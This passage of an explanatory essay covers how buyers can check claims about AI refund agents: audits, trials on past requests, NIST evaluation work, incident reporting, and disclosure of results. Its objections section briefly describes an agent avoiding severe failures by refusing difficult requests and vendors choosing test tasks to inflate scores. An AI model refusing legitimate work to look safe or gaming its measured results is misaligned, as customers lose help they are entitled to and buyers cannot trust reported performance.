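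Audits can test figures from live operation, which no benchmark can reproduce. In an earlier example, a vendor counted 700 of a shop's 1,000 requests as resolved, although 150 of those customers had given up. An auditor who contacted a random 200 of the 700 would expect to find about 43 who did not get what they wanted. If all 200 replied, the auditor's estimate of the total would usually be within about 35 of the true 150. But many would not reply, and those who gave up might be the least likely to, so the auditor would also need to check whether customers had contacted the shop again by phone or email.

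A trial on the buyer's own work provides the most relevant evidence. The shop could run each agent on 300 randomly chosen past refund requests, using a copy of its records so that no real money moves. Staff would check the results, including cases where the shop's original decision might have been wrong. Checking 300 results from each agent would cost $1,200, and the fees would add $390. Choosing Y over X saves $880 a month, so the trial would pay for itself in less than two months.

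NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft four-stage method for designing this kind of test around an organisation's own goals. Large buyers can also make testing a condition of sale. NIST has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A small shop has less bargaining power, but it can refuse to sign a long contract until the trial is over.

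Reports of failures in use can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. The Princeton group mentions a New York City chatbot that gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question in 2024. The city needed to run this kind of repeated test before launch. The group wants a reporting system like aviation's, in which staff can report errors anonymously and everyone can learn from them.

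That kind of system does not yet exist for ordinary agent failures. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing, evidence collection and clearer responsibilities as work still to do. Reports also need to include how much the agent was used. Twenty wrong refunds is an error rate of 2% if the agent handled 1,000 requests, but only 0.002% if it handled a million. Without usage figures, readers can't account for the fact that a widely used agent will attract more reports than a little-used one that fails more often.

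### Objections to disclosure

Small vendors may not be able to afford all this. At the prices given earlier for ThinkingBox, 2,000 runs would cost only about $170 to $630. But if each of 400 tasks took an hour to write and check at $50 an hour, the tasks would cost $20,000. Forty vendors could share them for $500 each. A vendor could also run a smaller test and report the wider margin of error, which would be about four points either way for a 95% success rate on 100 tasks. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. For a refund agent they probably should, since vendors would often run no test otherwise.

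A more serious problem is that vendors will tune their agents to whatever they have to disclose. An agent can avoid severe failures by refusing difficult requests, and a vendor can raise the agent's discrimination score by testing only very easy and nearly impossible tasks. Publishing the measures together makes such tuning harder, because the refusals would show up as tasks passed to staff. Using new tasks for each test also helps. But the International Network warns that automated scoring favours qualities that machines can measure easily, so buyers still need people to read some of the output.

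Vendors may also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or customer data. The results on the list reveal little about how an agent works, and a vendor can give a version number for its harness without publishing the code. Test cases based on real customers are more sensitive. An auditor could inspect those under a confidentiality agreement, but the buyer would then have to trust the auditor. This gives the buyer another reason to run a trial.

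Results can go out of date within months as models and harnesses change, so a vendor should date every claim, tell buyers before it changes the model, and repeat the test afterwards. A retest of 100 tasks would almost certainly reveal a fall from 95% to 80%, but its margin of error is about five points, so it could easily miss a fall to 93%. Terminal-Bench gives each task a version number and keeps the agents' output, so when its makers correct a grader, they can grade the old output again without paying for new runs.

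No single set of tasks suits every buyer, but vendors can publish results for each kind of request and let buyers calculate their own averages. In the invented test, Agent Y got 10% of split-card purchases right and about 99% of the rest:

expected success rate = share of split-card purchases × 10% + share of other purchases × 99%

Split-card purchases made up 8% of requests in the test, and the overall result was 92%. A shop where they make up 2% of requests could expect about 97%, and one where they make up 20% could expect only about 81%. These estimates hold only if requests within each category are similar from shop to shop, so a buyer with an unusual refund policy would still need a trial.
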